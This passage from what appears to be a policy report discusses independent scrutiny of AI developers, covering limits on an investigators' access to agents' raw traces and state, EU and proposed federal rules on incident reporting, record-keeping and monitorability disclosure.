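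The other objection is that the proposal would expose trade secrets. Redwood accepts that it would involve sharing some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies this. It suggests that outsiders could verify a report without seeing a model's design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies also hide raw traces to make their models harder to copy, and the July investigation is useful evidence on whether they can keep traces from the public and still allow scrutiny. OpenAI let the investigators read raw traces but allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts, and it removed details such as the size of the agents' budgets. The investigators state that, except where they noted otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

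But OpenAI also chose the questions with the investigators, set the dates they could examine, and could remove any non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues stand by the report's conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting it. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

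### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for leading AI developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

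A duty to report incidents gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it does not by itself make a company keep its agents' messages, record who read them or let outsiders trace them. A company with poor logs could report an incident promptly and still be unable to explain it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that people must still be able to scrutinise AI as it becomes more capable. For groups of agents, that would require rules on record-keeping as well as incident reporting.

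The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to disclose how well their AI systems can be monitored, through the reports to the AI Office that Constantin describes. But those reports are part of a code of practice, which is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The reports also go to the regulator, so customers and outside researchers may never see them.

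*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that US senators proposed a measure in September 2026 under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.
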